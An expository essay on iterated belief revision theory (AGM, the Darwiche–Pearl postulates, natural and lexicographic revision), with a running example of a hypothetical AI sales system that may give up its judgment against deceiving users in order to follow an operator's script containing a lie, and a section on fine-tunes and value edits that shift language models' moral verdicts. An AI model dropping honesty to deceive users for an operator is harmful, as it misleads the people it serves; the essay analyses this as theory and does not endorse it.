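# Iterated belief revision and the persistence of protected moral judgments

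## What does revising a belief once leave undecided?

Belief revision is the study of how an agent should change its beliefs when it accepts new information that may contradict them. It became a subject of its own in the 1980s, and most work in it still starts from the AGM theory, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), the subject grew out of research by computer scientists, who needed procedures for updating databases, and by philosophers, who wanted criteria for rational changes of opinion. Norms also played a part from the beginning, since AGM came partly out of Alchourrón and Makinson's earlier work on changes in legal codes.

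Logic alone does not settle how to change one's mind. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) gives the example of someone who believes that John comes from Portugal, that Pedro comes from Massaguassú and that the two are compatriots. This person infers that Massaguassú is in Portugal, then learns that it is in Brazil. They must give up at least one of the three original beliefs, but it could be any of them.

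AGM deals with one such change at a time, while the theory of iterated belief revision deals with the long series of changes that most agents face. The difference matters most for beliefs that an agent is supposed to keep. A firmly held moral judgment may survive one change intact and still be given up at the next, and AGM leaves open whether it will be.

### Belief sets and the AGM postulates

AGM represents an agent's opinions by a belief set, which contains everything the agent currently accepts and all its logical consequences. No real agent believes all the consequences of its beliefs. Isaac Levi, whose work in the 1970s posed many of the field's problems, suggested reading the set as what the agent is committed to believing.

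A revision takes a belief set and one new sentence, the input, and returns a new belief set. Eight postulates constrain the result. The new set must be closed under consequence (Closure) and contain the input (Success). It may contain nothing beyond what follows from the old beliefs and the input together (Inclusion), and if the input does not contradict the old beliefs, it must contain all of that (Vacuity). It must be consistent unless the input is a contradiction (Consistency). Logically equivalent inputs must give the same result (Extensionality). Together, the last two postulates, Superexpansion and Subexpansion, require that if q is compatible with what the agent believes after accepting p, then accepting "p and q" has the same result as accepting p and simply adding q.

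Success is the most controversial of the eight postulates. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, an agent might reasonably find some statements so implausible that nothing could make it believe them, and Success rules this out. Friedman and Halpern, in *Belief Revision*, discuss a reading on which the postulate is less strange. Suppose a scientist who believes that heavy objects fall faster drops a textbook and a novel from the tower of Pisa and sees them land together. She will probably not abandon her theory after one trial. She has observed the result but has not yet accepted the general claim that weight makes no difference. If an input is by definition a sentence the agent has come to accept, Success is close to trivial, and the agent makes the hard decision, whether to accept the sentence, before the revision starts.

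Writers on AGM usually motivate the postulates by minimal change, which means that an agent should not give up or add beliefs unnecessarily. The postulates enforce this only weakly. *Iterated Belief Revision, Revised* (Jin and Thielscher, 2006) describes amnesic revision, in which an agent adds the input to its old beliefs if they are consistent with it. If the input contradicts any of them, the agent discards all its old beliefs and keeps only the input and its consequences. A traveller who learned that her train leaves at six, not five, would also lose unrelated beliefs, such as what her name is. Amnesic revision nevertheless satisfies every AGM postulate, so a sensible choice of which beliefs to keep must depend on something beyond the postulates.

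### Worlds in order of plausibility

A ranking of worlds usually determines that choice. A world assigns true or false to every basic sentence, so two basic sentences give four worlds. A plausibility ordering ranks all the worlds, allowing ties, and the agent believes whatever holds in all the most plausible ones. To revise by an input, the agent finds the most plausible worlds in which the input is true and believes whatever holds in all of them. Adam Grove proved in 1988 that every such ordering yields a revision that satisfies the AGM postulates, and that every revision that satisfies them comes from orderings of this kind.

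Take an AI system that a company, its operator, has deployed to sell things. Let m be the judgment "do not deceive users for gain" and a the commitment "follow the operator's sales script", both read as claims about what the system ought to do, so that each can be true or false. In the world ma both hold. In m¬a the first holds and the second does not, and so on for ¬ma and ¬m¬a. Suppose that the system starts with this ordering, most plausible worlds first:

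{ma, m¬a} | {¬ma, ¬m¬a}

Braces enclose worlds that tie, and a bar marks a step down in the ranking. The system believes m because m holds in both of the top worlds. It has no view yet on whether to follow the script, because a holds in only one of them.

Treating norms as plain sentences is a simplification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that researchers who applied AGM to norms had to modify it fairly extensively. One model of legislation, for example, adds explicit times to handle retroactive laws. The simplified version is enough for asking how firmly one judgment is held relative to others.

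The ordering also determines how hard each belief is to give up, which is its entrenchment. Gärdenfors's idea was that an agent forced to choose between a law of nature and a report of a single fact should in general keep the law, because it explains more. Entrenchment depends on the most plausible world in which the belief is false. The less plausible that world is, the more entrenched the belief. In the starting state, the most plausible world without m is one step below the top, while the most plausible world without a is at the top. So m is more entrenched than a, which the system does not yet believe.

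Suppose the system also comes to believe a, and then accepts that m and a cannot both hold, perhaps because the script contains a lie about a discount. Call this input "not both". The system will give up whichever belief is less entrenched. If m is more entrenched, the most plausible world without a is more plausible than every world without m, so m must hold in it. That world satisfies "not both", and every world without m is less plausible. The most plausible worlds that satisfy the input therefore contain m without a, so the system keeps m and drops a. If a is more entrenched, the system drops m by the same argument. If the two are equally entrenched, it ends up believing neither.

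A judgment such as m is protected when the agent believes it and it is more entrenched than the commitments it may conflict with. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) use a related notion in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, where they describe core beliefs as commitments that receive greater protection than peripheral ones. This protection is only comparative. When the agent must give up either m or a less entrenched commitment, it keeps m. But if the agent accepts ¬m as input, Success requires the new belief set to contain ¬m, however implausible the worlds where m is false were before.

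### The second input

Two agents can have all the same beliefs and still revise them differently when they learn the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel industry subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two separate beliefs. Bob's basic beliefs are that the party will support the subsidy and that Ms. Smith will vote for it if and only if the party does. When they learn that the party will not support it, Abe still believes that Ms. Smith will vote for it, while Bob concludes that she will not. Because of cases like this, theorists distinguish the belief set from the epistemic state, which is the belief set together with whatever determines how it will change, usually a plausibility ordering.

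Now let the sales system accept a from its starting state. The best world with a is ma, so ma alone occupies the top of the new ordering, and the system believes both m and a. AGM fixes that much. It places no restriction on the rest of the ordering, as Booth and Meyer (2006), in *Admissible and Restrained Revision*, observe. Here are two of the orderings that it permits:

m-first: {ma} | {m¬a} | {¬ma, ¬m¬a}

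a-first: {ma} | {¬ma} | {m¬a} | {¬m¬a}

The m-first and a-first states have identical belief sets, but revising them by "not both", which rules out ma, gives different results. In the m-first state, the best remaining world is m¬a, so the system keeps its judgment that it should not deceive users for gain and drops the script. In the a-first state, the best remaining world is ¬ma, so the system keeps following the script and gives up that judgment.

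The system keeps m if it accepts only a, and it also keeps m if it accepts only "not both", because the best world is then m¬a. Together the two inputs imply that m is false. Success guarantees only that the system accepts the latest input, so the system has to give up either m or the first input. In the a-first state, m had already lost its protection when a came in, even though the system still believed m and its belief set had changed only by the addition of a and its consequences.

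AGM permits all thirteen ways of ranking the three worlds below ma, counting ties. After learning "not both", the system keeps m under three of these rankings, rejects it under seven, and leaves it undecided under three. These counts measure how much the theory leaves open, not how likely each outcome is. If all three lower worlds tie, the revision is amnesic, and the system retains "not both" but loses its preference between m and a.

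Huber (2014), in *Belief Revision I*, finds the same gap in an everyday case. Sophia believes that it will rain on Tuesday, that Wednesday will be sunny and that weather forecasts are always reliable. Her belief about Wednesday is the least entrenched and her belief about forecasts the most. On Monday she learns that the forecast predicts rain for both days, so she gives up her least entrenched belief, that Wednesday will be sunny. Then Tuesday turns out sunny. She must now doubt either that forecasts are always reliable or that she heard Monday's forecast correctly. To choose, she needs to know which belief is now more entrenched, but Monday's revision gave her only a new set of beliefs, without a new entrenchment ordering.

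Friedman and Halpern conclude that a theory of repeated change should revise rankings, whereas AGM revises belief sets. Huber reports that Gärdenfors and Hans Rott called this demand categorical matching, meaning that a revision has to return the same kind of object it started from so that the result can be revised again.

When the second input is compatible with what the agent believes after the first, the AGM postulates already determine the outcome, and accepting p and then q leads to the same beliefs as accepting "p and q" at once. The outcome depends on the unregulated part of the ordering only when a later input contradicts the agent's current beliefs. Such inputs are also the ones that can make an agent give up a judgment it already holds.

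One might fill the gap by looking at the order of arrival. *Preferred History Semantics for Iterated Updates* describes an agent with no prior opinions who learns two logically independent things, one after the other, and then learns that they are not both true. One would naturally expect the agent to keep whichever it learned last. In the sales system, that would favour the script over m simply because the script came later, and it is far from obvious that a moral judgment should yield for that reason. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four further postulates in 1997 to restrict the lower part of the ordering. These postulates still allow several rival rules, of which natural, lexicographic and restrained revision are the best known, and two of these rules produce the m-first and a-first orderings above.

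### Fine-tunes, value edits and what a model believes

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on very many numerical parameters, which developers set by training it to predict text. A fine-tune is further training of an existing model on new data. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) explains that this works much like the original training, except that the data are more specialised and people may give feedback on which outputs are correct. A value edit is a direct change to the parameters, meant to alter one judgment. *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (2025) describes the aim as replacing the model's moral judgment on a given behaviour while preserving its responses to all other inputs. Ripa and Davies (2026), in *CounterMoral*, assembled more than 1,200 templates for testing such changes. One is meant to shift the model's verdict on cheating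 in an exam from "dishonesty" to "creativity". The techniques they tried include ROME, which rewrites some of the weights in a single layer of the network. They call an edit reliable if the new judgment becomes the model's most probable answer. Reliability in this sense roughly corresponds to Success, and the aim of preserving all other responses roughly corresponds to minimal change.

The analogy is loose because a language model has no explicit belief set. Training compresses regularities from a large body of text into the model's parameters, and the model can then reuse the same information in many contexts. *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that this reuse can make later revision difficult. Since there is no list of beliefs in which to look up m, saying that a model has kept m means that it still gives the judgments m calls for when someone tests it.

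A single question is a poor test of whether a model holds a belief. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) takes up a proposal that attributing a belief should depend on accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, instead of a single verbal report. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) looks for answers that stay consistent across related questions. Sokol and colleagues check whether a model endorses a proposition, gives reasons for it and draws inferences from it.

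There is decent evidence that tests of this sort measure something stable. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked a range of models for 16 different outputs on each of 500 cases in each of three domains (screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf and predicting social science experiments). They then tried to predict held-out answers from one hidden number per case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the answers correctly in about 80 to 95 percent of comparisons; weaker models scored much lower. None of the three domains is moral, so applying the result to judgments like m is an extrapolation.

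Fine-tuning can also change more than the sentences a model repeats. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), models trained to believe they were worthless stated a need of their own less often than models trained to believe they were worthy. The gap was 12.5 to 15.3 percentage points in four sets of results and 6.9 in a fifth. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* argues against all such claims about belief, on the grounds that models learn to predict tokens (small pieces of text), so any implicit beliefs they have are about statistical correlations between tokens. The comparison with revision theory requires only asking whether a model's tested judgments survive repeated training, which even a sceptic can do.

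Models in the m-first and a-first states would both reject deception when asked about it, and both would follow an honest script. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to present a case in which the script requires a lie and see which commitment the model drops.

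## What do the Darwiche–Pearl postulates require?

The AGM postulates govern what an agent believes after one input, but they do little to preserve its conditional beliefs, which are what it would believe if it accepted a further input. For example, the sales system starts with the conditional belief that m would still hold if it learned "not both", but it has lost that belief in the a-first state. Darwiche and Pearl (1997), in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, proposed four postulates to address this.

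### From belief sets to epistemic states

An early version of the postulates, from 1994, applied to belief sets and contradicted AGM. Friedman and Halpern report that Freund and Lehmann traced the contradiction to C2. Under C2, an agent that accepts p and later accepts something incompatible with p must end up with the beliefs it would have had if it had never accepted p.

An example shows the contradiction. One system believes a and has no view on m. Another believes only that m and a have the same truth value. After each accepts m, both have the same belief set, which includes m and a. Each then accepts ¬m. By C2, the first system must still believe a, while the second must believe ¬a. But if revision depends only on the current belief set and the input, both systems must end up with the same beliefs.

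In the 1997 version, revision operates on an epistemic state. Revising two states that have the same belief set by the same input can then produce different beliefs, which removes the contradiction. Darwiche and Pearl did not define exactly what an epistemic state contains, but they required it to determine a belief set. They showed that if revision satisfies the AGM postulates, rewritten for states, each state has a plausibility ordering that determines what the agent believes after the next input.

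The rewriting weakened Extensionality, which now requires equivalent inputs to give the same beliefs only when the starting states are identical. Booth and Meyer think this is too weak because it allows two agents, one accepting p and the other "not not p", to end up with the same beliefs but different orderings. A later input could then lead them to different beliefs. Booth and Meyer therefore require equivalent inputs to produce the same ordering.

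### The four postulates

Each postulate has a version for beliefs (C1–C4) and a version for worlds (CR1–CR4). In the table, the agent accepts p first and q later. The right-hand column describes what happens to the ordering when the agent accepts p.

| | Beliefs | Worlds |
|---|---|---|
| C1, CR1 | If q entails p, accepting p and then q leads to the same beliefs as accepting q alone. | Two worlds in which p is true keep their relative order. |
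| C2, CR2 | If q entails ¬p, accepting p and then q leads to the same beliefs as accepting q alone. | Two worlds in which p is false keep their relative order. |
| C3, CR3 | If the agent would believe p after accepting q alone, it believes p after accepting p and then q. | A world with p that was more plausible than a world without p stays more plausible. |
| C4, CR4 | If the agent would not believe ¬p after accepting q alone, it does not believe ¬p after accepting p and then q. | A world with p that was at least as plausible as a world without p stays at least as plausible. |

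If an agent accepts that lying to children is wrong and later accepts that all lying is wrong, C1 requires it to end up with the beliefs it would have formed from the general rule alone. If it accepts that a colleague broke a promise and later accepts that he did not, C2 requires it to drop any conclusion it drew from the broken promise, such as that he owed someone an apology, unless it would have believed that anyway.

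For C3, suppose that an agent would conclude that Ann ought to help her neighbour if it learned that she had promised to. If the agent already accepts that she ought to help, it must still accept this after learning of the promise. For C4, suppose that learning how much the help will cost would leave the agent undecided about Ann's duty. If the agent first accepts that she ought to help and then learns the cost, it may become undecided, but it must not conclude that she has no such duty.

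Darwiche and Pearl proved that, given the rewritten AGM postulates, each postulate about beliefs is equivalent to its counterpart about worlds. To see why for C1, take any two worlds in which p is true, and let q be the sentence true in only those two. The agent's beliefs after accepting q depend only on which of the two worlds is more plausible, or whether they tie. Since q entails p, C1 requires those beliefs to be the same whether or not the agent accepted p first, so accepting p cannot have changed the order of the two worlds. Conversely, if accepting p never reorders the worlds in which p is true, then for any q that entails p, the most plausible worlds in which q is true stay the same.

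### What the postulates guarantee for m

Rehearsal, which means revising by m when the agent already believes m, can never weaken m. AGM ensures that the belief set stays the same, and CR3 extends the guarantee to entrenchment. If m is more entrenched than some other commitment b, then the most plausible world where b is false is one where m is true, and it ranks above every world where m is false. CR3 preserves that ranking when the agent rehearses m, so m stays more entrenched than b however often the agent rehearses it.

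The postulates do not require rehearsal to strengthen the belief in m, since an agent that leaves its ordering unchanged when it hears m again satisfies all four. Friedman and Halpern point out that hearing something again may reasonably strengthen a belief. In their example, an agent believes both p and q, but q more strongly. If it learned that the two are not both true, it would give up p. But if it had been told p once more beforehand, it might have come to believe p more strongly than q, and it would then give up q instead.

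If the input is some other sentence, such as a, the main constraints are CR1 and CR2. The worlds where a is true keep their order among themselves, and so do the worlds where a is false. Accepting a therefore cannot change whether the system would keep m on later learning something that entails a or something that entails ¬a. Suppose the sales system accepts a, that it ought to follow the script, and then learns that a is false. By C2, it must believe what it would have believed on learning ¬a in its starting state, and that includes m.

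A world without m can overtake a world with m only if the input is true in the first and false in the second. When the sales system accepts a, the only such pair is ¬ma, where the system should follow the script and deception is acceptable, and m¬a, where it should neither deceive nor follow the script. The danger to m is that ¬ma may overtake m¬a.

### The pairs that the postulates leave open

*Elementary Belief Revision Operators* (Chandler and Booth, 2022) presents the postulates in a table relating the order of two worlds before an input to their order afterwards. In the version below, x and y are any two worlds that are not among the most plausible worlds satisfying the input, since AGM already puts those at the top.

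| Before the input | Afterwards, if x and y agree on the input | Afterwards, if only x satisfies the input |
|---|---|---|
| x more plausible than y | x more plausible | x more plausible |
| x and y tied | tied | tied, or x more plausible |
| x less plausible than y | x less plausible | any order |

The agent has a choice only when x satisfies the input, y does not, and x did not already rank higher. Both kinds of open case come up when the sales system accepts a. The world ¬ma satisfies the input, and before the revision it was tied with ¬m¬a and less plausible than m¬a. Of the thirteen orderings that AGM allows below ma, the postulates permit four. They are listed here with the system's verdict on m if it then learns "not both":

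keeps m: {ma} | {m¬a} | {¬ma, ¬m¬a}

keeps m: {ma} | {m¬a} | {¬ma} | {¬m¬a}

undecided: {ma} | {m¬a, ¬ma} | {¬m¬a}

rejects m: {ma} | {¬ma} | {m¬a} | {¬m¬a}

Natural, restrained and lexicographic revision, and a numerical rule that Darwiche and Pearl proposed, each select a different one of these orderings. C1–C4 exclude the other nine of the thirteen possibilities, including the amnesic one, but they permit the a-first ordering, under which the system gives up m. An argument that m should survive must therefore rest on more than the four postulates.

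Ties can also make the system lose a judgment. Suppose the system has no view on m when it accepts a, then accepts m, and then learns ¬a. The worlds m¬a and ¬m¬a were tied just before it accepted m, and C1–C4 allow it to leave them tied. If it does, it has no view on m after learning ¬a, although nothing it learned counted against m. Jin and Thielscher object that the postulates therefore permit rules under which an agent loses everything it has newly learned as soon as it learns a fact that contradicts some current belief. They propose a further postulate, Independence, which requires the agent to break such ties in favour of the input.

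### Judgments that arrive in a bundle

Most critics of the postulates have focused on C2. Delgrande and Jin (2012), in *Parallel Belief Revision*, describe someone who has no idea who was at a party, hears from a reliable source that Alice and Bob both went, and later learns that Alice did not. It would be natural to keep believing that Bob was there. But if "Alice and Bob went" counts as a single input, the later news contradicts it, and C2 then requires this person to have no view about Bob, as if the source had never spoken.

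The same thing can happen to m. Suppose the system starts with no opinions, so all four worlds are tied, and then accepts "m and a" as one input, perhaps because both appear in the same policy document. The world ma moves to the top, and CR2 keeps the other three tied. If the system then learns ¬a, the best remaining worlds are m¬a and ¬m¬a, so it no longer believes m. This happens however many facts the input combines. Delgrande and Jin imagine an agent that is given a trillion facts as one long conjunction. When it learns that one of them is false, it loses all the others.

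The objection applies only to judgments for which the bundle was the agent's only support. If m and a had arrived as separate inputs, with m first, accepting m would have put the agent in the starting state of the earlier example. CR2 would then have kept m¬a above ¬m¬a when a arrived, so m would have survived the later denial of a. A judgment that was more entrenched than a before the bundle arrived is also safe, because under C2 the denial of a leaves the agent with the beliefs it would have had if the bundle had never arrived.

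Delgrande and Jin nevertheless think the case against C2 is far from clear. Many of its critics accept C1, yet CR2 looks just as reasonable as CR1. If learning p is no reason to reorder the worlds where p is true, it is hard to see why it should be a reason to reorder the worlds where p is false. C2 is also the only one of the four postulates that excludes amnesic revision, so an agent that dropped it without a replacement could lose far more than one bundle. Sometimes an agent should also give up the whole bundle. For example, someone who finds that one of a source's claims is false may sensibly stop trusting the rest.

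They think the problem arises because a single sentence cannot express the difference between one piece of information with two parts and two pieces that arrive together, so they let an agent revise by a set of sentences. Revising by the set containing m and a gives the same beliefs as revising by "m and a", but a different ordering of worlds. The best world with m and without a ranks above the world with neither, so an agent that later learns ¬a keeps m. This seems the right kind of repair for moral judgments. Whether the agent should give up m along with a depends on whether the two had the same support. The logical form of the input does not contain that information, so someone has to supply it.

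The philosopher Robert Stalnaker found a case in which C2 not only erases a belief but restores one that better evidence had overturned. *When is an example a counterexample?* (Pacuit, Pedersen and Romeijn, 2013) examines it in detail. Two fair coins lie in separate boxes. Alice reports that the coin in box 1 is heads up, and Bert reports the same of the coin in box 2. Carla and Dora, who are more reliable, then report that the coins in boxes 1 and 2 are tails up. Finally Elmer, the most reliable witness, reports that the coin in box 1 is heads up. Nobody has challenged Dora's report, so one would expect the agent to keep believing it. But if Carla's and Dora's reports form one input, Elmer's report contradicts that input, and C2 requires the agent to return to believing that both coins are heads up. In the same way, a system that accepted "m and a", then "neither m nor a", and then a again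 would recover m along with a.

Pacuit and colleagues reply that the story omits the most important detail, which is how the reports are related. They build probabilistic models in which each report has a small chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the agent continues to believe Dora, as Stalnaker thinks it should. If one witness's error makes the other's report less reliable, the agent ends up believing that both coins are heads up, as C2 requires. They then let the chance of error become infinitely small, which turns these models into revisions that satisfy AGM. The models defend AGM better than they defend C2, because their inputs are reports. Two reports can both occur even when their claims are incompatible, so C2 does not apply to them.

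### Should unrelated beliefs stay put?

In 1999 Rohit Parikh proposed an axiom to keep an input from changing unrelated beliefs. If an agent's beliefs divide into two parts with no basic sentences in common, and the input uses only the basic sentences of one part, the other part must stay the same. This axiom conflicts with each of the Darwiche–Pearl postulates.

Suppose that the system believes both m and a. Parikh's axiom would require it to keep m if it learned ¬a, so m¬a must be more plausible than ¬m¬a. The system then accepts "a and not m". The axiom would now require it to keep ¬m if it learned ¬a, so ¬m¬a must be more plausible than m¬a. But "a and not m" is false in both of those worlds, so CR2 forbids the system to reorder them. If the system later learns ¬a, the claim that made it give up m turns out to be partly false. C2 then restores m, whereas Parikh's axiom requires the system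 to keep rejecting it.

Peppas, Fotinopoulos and Seremetaki (2008), in *Conflicts between Relevance-Sensitive and Iterated Belief Revision*, proved that each of C1–C4 is incompatible with Parikh's axiom. Their proof used a language with three basic sentences and one particular ordering. Aravanis, Peppas and Williams (2019), in *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision*, extended the result to finite languages of any size. They showed that for every belief set that divides into two unrelated parts, there is an epistemic state with that belief set, and an input, for which any AGM revision that satisfies Parikh's axiom both before and after the input must violate all of C1–C4.

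They proved a stronger result for C2. C2 conflicts with the axiom in every state whose belief set divides in this way, and in every state where the agent has some beliefs but none about at least two of the basic sentences. The theorems show that an agent cannot follow both sets of requirements at every state and for every input. They do not imply that an agent that follows C1–C4 disturbs unrelated beliefs at every step. Mukesh Dalal's well-known rule ranks worlds by how many basic sentences would have to change from what the agent now believes. It satisfies AGM and Parikh's axiom, so it must violate the Darwiche–Pearl postulates.

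The clash with C1 suggests that Parikh's axiom is sometimes wrong. Suppose the system believes m and a, with m more entrenched, and learns that they are not both true, so it keeps m and rejects a. If it later learns ¬m, C1 requires it to believe a again. That seems right, because the system gave up a only to keep m. Parikh's axiom requires it to go on rejecting a, because m and ¬a have no basic sentence in common. The axiom depends only on vocabulary, so it makes no difference that the system rejected a because of m.

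### Is an ordering enough?

So far the ordering has represented the whole epistemic state. Booth and Chandler, in *The Irreducibility of Iterated to Single Revision*, argue that it cannot always do so. In their examples, a person's friends Sam and Pam are invited to a party far out of town, and the person thinks the journey will deter them both. In one version, the person also believes that Sam and Pam dislike each other, and in another, that they have never met.

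In both versions, if the person learned that one friend was going, they would still expect the other to stay at home, since the venue would be no closer. If they learned that at least one was going, they would not know which. The ordering is therefore the same in both versions. The most plausible world is the one where neither goes, followed by a tie between the two worlds where only one goes, and then the world where both do. Now the person learns that Pam is going, and afterwards that Sam is. They can reasonably conclude that both will be there if Sam and Pam have never met, but that Pam has made other plans if the two dislike each other.

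The disagreement falls in one of the open cells of Chandler and Booth's table. The world where both go satisfies the input "Pam is going", and it was less plausible than the world where only Sam goes, so C1–C4 permit any order between them. If Booth and Chandler are right, no rule that uses only the ordering can order these two worlds correctly in both versions. The worlds ¬ma and m¬a, whose order determines whether m survives, fall in the same cell. Whether accepting the script should weaken m may depend on whether the system treats the script as a reason against m, and its ordering may not record that.

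A defender of orderings could add worlds so that the ordering also covers whether Sam and Pam get on. Booth and Chandler reply that an agent with no concepts beyond "Pam is going" and "Sam is going" could still reasonably treat the two as related or as unrelated. They also find it unattractive to represent some agents by orderings and others by something richer.

Aravanis and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by proof. They constructed a revision rule that satisfies C1–C4 and under which an agent can accept ¬a, then a, and return to the ordering it started with. If it then accepts ¬a again, it moves to a different ordering from the one it reached the first time. No rule that works on orderings alone can reproduce this behaviour. The construction shows that C1–C4 allow such agents, but the claim that a rational agent might need to be one rests on examples like the party. Natural, lexicographic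 and restrained revision all treat the ordering as the whole state, so the objection applies to all three.

### Inputs, sources and a changing world

Friedman and Halpern doubt that anyone can judge postulates such as these without first saying what an input is. If inputs are observations that the agent knows to be true, it can never accept p and later accept something that contradicts p, so C2 never applies. If inputs are claims that must be weighed against what the agent already believes, even Success fails. Few moral claims are as certain as a known observation, so the dispute over C2 matters for a judgment like m. Friedman and Halpern also observe that natural revision satisfies all four postulates although Darwiche and Pearl dislike its results, which suggests that the postulates do not capture everything the two intended.

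Stalnaker is more pessimistic. Pacuit and colleagues report his conclusion that little of substance can be said about iterated revision in any theory that cannot represent information about the agent's sources. The bundle cases partly support him, because in each of them the right answer changes when we add a fact about where the information came from. They give less reason to doubt C3 and C4, and the guarantee that rehearsal never weakens m depends only on C3.

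C1–C4 also assume that the facts stay the same while the agent's information about them improves. If an operator replaces its sales script, however, the system's old belief about the script was true until the script changed. Researchers call the response to such a change an update rather than a revision. Guan, Zhu and colleagues (2023) adapted C1–C4 to updates in *An Investigation of Darwiche and Pearl's Postulates for Iterated Belief Update*. They proved that C1 and C2 each contradict the standard postulates for updating, and found an update rule that satisfies C3 and C4. The earlier argument that m survives the loss of the script relied on C2, so it covers a system that was mistaken about its script but not one whose operator has changed the script.

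## How do natural and lexicographic revision treat older commitments?

C1–C4 leave open whether a world that satisfies the input may overtake a more plausible world that does not. The sales system keeps m after revising by "not both" only if ¬ma remains less plausible than m¬a when the script comes in.

Natural and lexicographic revision settle such cases in opposite extreme ways. Under natural revision, only the most plausible worlds in which the input is true move ahead of other worlds. Under lexicographic revision, every world in which the input is true ranks above every world in which it is false. Booth and Meyer therefore call natural revision the most conservative rule that satisfies AGM and C1–C4, and lexicographic revision the least conservative.

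Both rules date from 1988, when Spohn considered and rejected them in *Ordinal Conditional Functions*. He thought that an agent following the lexicographic rule would accept new information too firmly, and that one following the natural rule would accept it too weakly. Both rules still found advocates in the 1990s.

### Natural revision

Boutilier (1992), in *Sequences of Revisions*, named natural revision and gave the main argument for it. He argued that if an agent should not give up beliefs unnecessarily, it should also change its plausibility ordering only as much as AGM requires, because its conditional beliefs depend on that ordering.

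The procedure is to find the most plausible worlds in which the input is true, move them to the top, and leave all the others in their existing order. When the sales system accepts a, only ma moves. The world m¬a, which had been tied with it, stays behind on a level of its own:

{ma} | {m¬a} | {¬ma, ¬m¬a}

This is the m-first state. Boutilier considered keeping the number of levels fixed, but two levels give amnesic revision, and three would require the agent to merge worlds from different levels. He found no principled way to choose which to merge, so he let the number of levels grow.

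Natural revision is the only rule that satisfies both the AGM postulates and a further postulate known as CB. If an agent has accepted p and believes that q is false, CB requires that accepting q give it the same beliefs it would have had if it had accepted q alone. Natural revision satisfies CB because q is false in all the worlds that moved to the top when the agent accepted p. The worlds in which q is true kept their order, so the best of them are the same as before.

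Boutilier also proved that natural revision preserves as many conditional beliefs as AGM permits. One of these is the sales system's belief that m would still hold if it learned "not both", so m remains protected after the script arrives. The same conservatism means that rehearsal has no effect, since revising by m leaves the whole ordering unchanged if the system already believes m.

### Lexicographic revision

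In lexicographic revision, the agent moves all the worlds in which the input is true above all those in which it is false, and keeps the old order within each group. The name comes from the way a dictionary orders words by their first letter and uses the second letter only when the first letters match. Here the input plays the part of the first letter and the old ordering that of the second. When the sales system accepts a, the result is the a-first state:

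{ma} | {¬ma} | {m¬a} | {¬m¬a}

The world ¬ma has risen from the lowest level to the second.

Writers on belief revision usually associate this rule with Nayak (1994), *Iterated belief change based on epistemic entrenchment*. Two years later, Nayak, Nelson and Polansky argued in *Belief change as change in epistemic entrenchment* that the input should be an entrenchment ordering, like the state it revises. A single sentence is then the simplest kind of input. In Chandler and Booth's account, the sentence gives an ordering with two levels, one for worlds where it is true and one for worlds where it is false.

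Booth and Meyer credit Nayak and his co-authors with Recalcitrance, the characteristic postulate of lexicographic revision. It requires an agent that accepts p and then q to still believe p if p and q are consistent. Lexicographic revision satisfies this because at least one world makes both sentences true and ranks above every world where p is false, so the most plausible worlds where q is true are also worlds where p is true. Lexicographic revision is the only rule that satisfies Recalcitrance, C1, C2 and the AGM postulates.

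Under this rule, rehearsing a commitment can make it more entrenched than another. If the system in the a-first state revises by m again, both worlds with m move above both worlds without it, and m becomes more entrenched than a.

### The same two inputs under each rule

According to Rott's *Bounded Revision* (2007), accepting p and then q under either rule leads to the same beliefs as either accepting "p and q" at once or accepting q alone. Natural revision combines the inputs when q is consistent with everything the agent believes after accepting p, whereas lexicographic revision requires only that q be consistent with p.

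After accepting a, the sales system believes both m and a, which contradicts "not both". Under natural revision, it therefore responds to "not both" as it would have in its starting state, and keeps m. Under lexicographic revision, it accepts both a and "not both", since they are consistent with each other, and so gives up m.

If the second input is ¬m instead, Success requires the system to give up m under either rule. The system keeps a under lexicographic revision but loses it under natural revision, because ¬m contradicts what it believed after accepting the script and its starting state contained no view on a.

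| Input after a | Natural revision | Lexicographic revision |
|---|---|---|
| "not both" | believes m, rejects a | believes a, rejects m |
| ¬m | rejects m, has no view on a | believes a, rejects m |

The upper row favours natural revision, at least for anyone who thinks that m should have priority over the script. The lower row favours lexicographic revision, because learning that deceiving users for gain is acceptable after all gives the system no reason to doubt that it should follow its script. The standard counterexamples to the two rules have the same structure as these rows, but they concern animals, where it is easier to agree on the right answer.

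### The red bird

In Darwiche and Pearl's counterexample to natural revision, which Booth and Meyer retell, observers see a strange animal that looks like a bird. As it comes closer, they see that it is red. An expert then examines it and concludes that it is not a bird. The observers should surely still believe that it is red, but under natural revision they no longer have any view on its colour.

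The calculation is the same as for the sales system, with "bird" replacing m and "red" replacing a. Before the observers saw the animal's colour, learning that it was not a bird would have left them with no view on its colour. Natural revision preserves this gap in their conditional beliefs, even though seeing that the animal was red gave them an excellent reason to fill it. Preserving conditional beliefs causes the problem here, but it also protects m from the script in the upper row of the table, so a defender of natural revision cannot simply give it up.

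The loss also depends on the order of events. If the expert had spoken first, the observers would have ended up believing the animal was red and not a bird. Boutilier accepts this kind of order dependence. He compares some inputs to a radical shift in an agent's beliefs and others to routine changes, and thinks a radical shift gives earlier routine information no special protection. The distinction correctly predicts when natural revision will discard an input, but it does little to justify the loss here, because the expert's verdict is radical about the kind of animal and has no bearing on its colour.

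CB also fits poorly with Boutilier's reason for studying sequences of revisions. In his example, one diagnostic test suggests that component A of a machine is faulty, and a later test suggests that the fault is in B, not A. He says that in many such cases an agent should not discard the earlier result, since it may affect how the agent takes in the later one. But if the later result contradicts what the agent believes after the earlier one, CB requires the agent to hold the same beliefs as if it had received only the later result.

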